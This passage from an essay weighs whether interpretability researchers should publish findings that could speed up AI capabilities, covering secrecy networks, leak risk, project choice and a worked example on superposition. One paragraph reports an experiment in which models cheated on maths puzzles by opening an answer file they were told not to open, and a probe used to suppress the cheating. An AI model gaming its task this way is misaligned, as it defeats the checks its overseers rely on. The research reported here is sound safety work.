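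A private document reaches only people the researchers already know. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares proposed a larger network across organisations, whose members would share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learned to advance frontier capabilities. He accepted that this would slow research down. He also thought that anyone campaigning for secrecy should target work that is openly about capabilities long before interpretability.

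The network might increase sharing as well as limit it, because some researchers who would otherwise keep their work to themselves might show it to somebody. In 2023 Lucius, who wanted researchers to plan for success, pointed out that organisations had few secure ways to discuss sensitive findings with each other. He suggested setting up confidentiality agreements early, even ones based only on honour, to avoid losing time later. A commenter on Soares's post had similar ideas, including lists of trusted organisations and perhaps a forum that is not on the public internet.

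Such a network would become harder to secure as it grew. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking a finding in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 members and 39% with 50. Many people who study the best models also work for companies that would profit from a leak to their own colleagues. Casper advised that risky work be done by people who have given up any stake in the profits, which would exclude most employees of AI companies. In the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post, someone asked for examples of sharing that worked across organisations. James Payor, who favoured less publication, had none to offer. He suggested a website where authors choose their readers, but could not quite picture it working.

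Secrecy has drawbacks even if it works. Another commenter on Soares's post argued that much of interpretability consists of making tools, which improve because many people use them, complain about them and fix small things. The commenter thought people underestimate the drawbacks of secrecy because they see interpretability as a search for one great insight. The examples given included cars and PyTorch, a software library that thousands of people have helped to improve. If outside users contribute ten improvements of 10% each, a tool becomes 2.6 times as good, compared with 1.3 times if a closed group manages only three.

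The commenter admitted that open tools would probably speed up capabilities, but preferred a world five years later in which capabilities were six months further ahead and everyone could easily look inside their models. This is a fair trade if developers use the tools for safety as well as performance, but only if the commenter's guess of six months is about right.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Cammarata published his essay before its technical companion paper was ready, and other researchers soon disputed his definitions. A small group of researchers who shared his assumptions might have accepted the 90% figure and built on it. The disappointing results for sparse autoencoders came out because several groups could test the same method and compare it with simpler ones.

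Withholding work also creates a selection problem if only the researchers who worry about capabilities do it, because those who worry least will then publish and build the fastest. If the network did find something that could make a model far stronger, its members would have to decide what to do with a lead they had promised not to use.

### Choosing what to study

Researchers can avoid some of these decisions by choosing different topics. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* favors studying what a model values over studying how it plans. It also suggests narrow studies of one model's workings, since these are less likely to help anyone build another. Another option it considers is leaving interpretability altogether. The commercial incentive would remain, so others might do the research less cautiously. But Mckernon and Shovelain suspected that commercially minded researchers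 already vastly outnumbered safety-minded ones. If so, the field would change little if the safety-minded researchers left, and they could do a lot of good elsewhere.

A commenter on the H3 case proposed a test for such targeted research. Researchers should be able to predict broadly any use of their findings, and that use should be for alignment. They could explore freely but report only the results that bear on the problem they set out to solve. Someone objected in reply that broader research can reveal problems nobody knew to look for. Researchers who studied only the known ways that models deceive people could miss a new one.

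A method that Goodfire announced on 5 November 2026 shows how targeted work can still be ambiguous. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth describes how researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers, and told them not to open the file. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, and the models learned to look almost every time. Goodfire used a probe to penalise signs of cheating inside the model, and says this sharply reduced the cheating. It had tested the method only on models about a three-hundredth the size of frontier systems.

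This work aims to make the model honest, so it passes the commenter's test. But a model that can't cheat may have to learn to solve the puzzles, and developers would pay for that ability too.

Nanda thinks the choice of project matters more than any rule about publishing. If publishing a result would do harm, he thinks the researcher should probably have worked on something else, and Casper gave much the same advice. Nanda does ask whether a result would directly help someone improve models without helping anyone understand them. But he thinks tracing every indirect effect is too difficult and too paralysing. He wants beginners to stop worrying, because a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to produce a real capabilities advance.

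He also wants interpretability researchers to gain status by discovering true things about models, not by raising a score. McGrath, by contrast, thinks one advantage of intentional design is that it gives the field something to measure and improve, namely whether interpretability tools make training produce the desired results. A clear measure would probably speed up interpretability, but it would also reward the findings that are easiest to turn into better models, whether or not they help with safety.

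Choosing projects well reduces the number of difficult publishing decisions but doesn't remove them. The study of induction heads was careful work on how models learn from earlier text, much the kind of project Nanda wants, and it still inspired H3.

### Deciding about one finding

Superposition, by which a network represents more features than it has neurons, makes a good test case because everyone in the debate has reason to care about it. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simple illustration. Neurons 1 and 2 active together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons gain nothing this way, but the number of pairs grows quickly. With *n* neurons there are

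$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so 10,000 neurons could represent about 50 million concepts.

The difficulty is that concepts can interfere with each other. If "cat" and "bread" are both present, all three neurons are active, so the network also seems to be representing "chair". Suppose a small independent team discovers how large models avoid this confusion. An auditor could use the discovery to decode a model's concepts much more accurately, and a designer might use it to fit more concepts into each layer and so get the same performance from a smaller model.

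Nanda thinks a better understanding of superposition is well worth its effect on capabilities. The commenter who favoured targeted research expected solving superposition to do more harm than good if powerful AI was far off, because developers would have years to exploit the solution. If powerful AI was close, the commenter thought the short-term help with alignment would matter more. Hobbhahn and Chan saw some appeal in models that were both more efficient and easier to understand, but expected developers to modify them by trial and error until they were no longer easy to understand.

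The team could start with rough numbers. Suppose publishing now has a safety benefit of 10 units, waiting six months reduces that benefit to 7, and the finding has a probability *q* of leading to a large capability gain that does 300 units of harm. The expected value of publishing now is then 10 − 300*q*. The expected value of waiting, then publishing only if the finding looks safe, is 7(1 − *q*), which is higher whenever *q* is above about 1%.

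That calculation assumes that six months of waiting would reveal the danger, but it might not, because researchers often learn what an insight is good for only after many others have tried to use it. The team itself would have to look for the danger by training two small models, one redesigned according to the rule, and comparing them. A gain of a factor of 1.05 would equal about a week of ordinary progress at Epoch's estimate, and the team could reasonably publish. A gain of a factor of 10, the size Hobbhahn and Chan imagined, would equal a year. However, the experiment is itself capabilities research, and its result might not hold for large models.

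If the gain looked large, the team might release a tool that decodes existing models and keep the rule private. But a capable engineer could probably work out the rule from the tool's code. Safety teams at frontier companies also need the tool most, and their colleagues could do the most with a more efficient design. If the companies gave it access, the team could instead audit their models itself and report only its findings.

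It would also have to consider how soon someone else will make the same discovery. Goodfire and the large AI companies are working on closely related questions, so this may happen within a year, in which case secrecy would delay the capability gain by no more than that. Cammarata's essay suggests that most neurons have one main meaning. If so, networks pack fewer unrelated concepts together than researchers believed, and the finding may be less useful to both auditors and designers.

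The team should publish everything if the measured gain is small. If the gain is large, it should share the rule only with a few trusted auditors and set a date to reconsider, since the reason for keeping it private disappears once another group publishes the rule.
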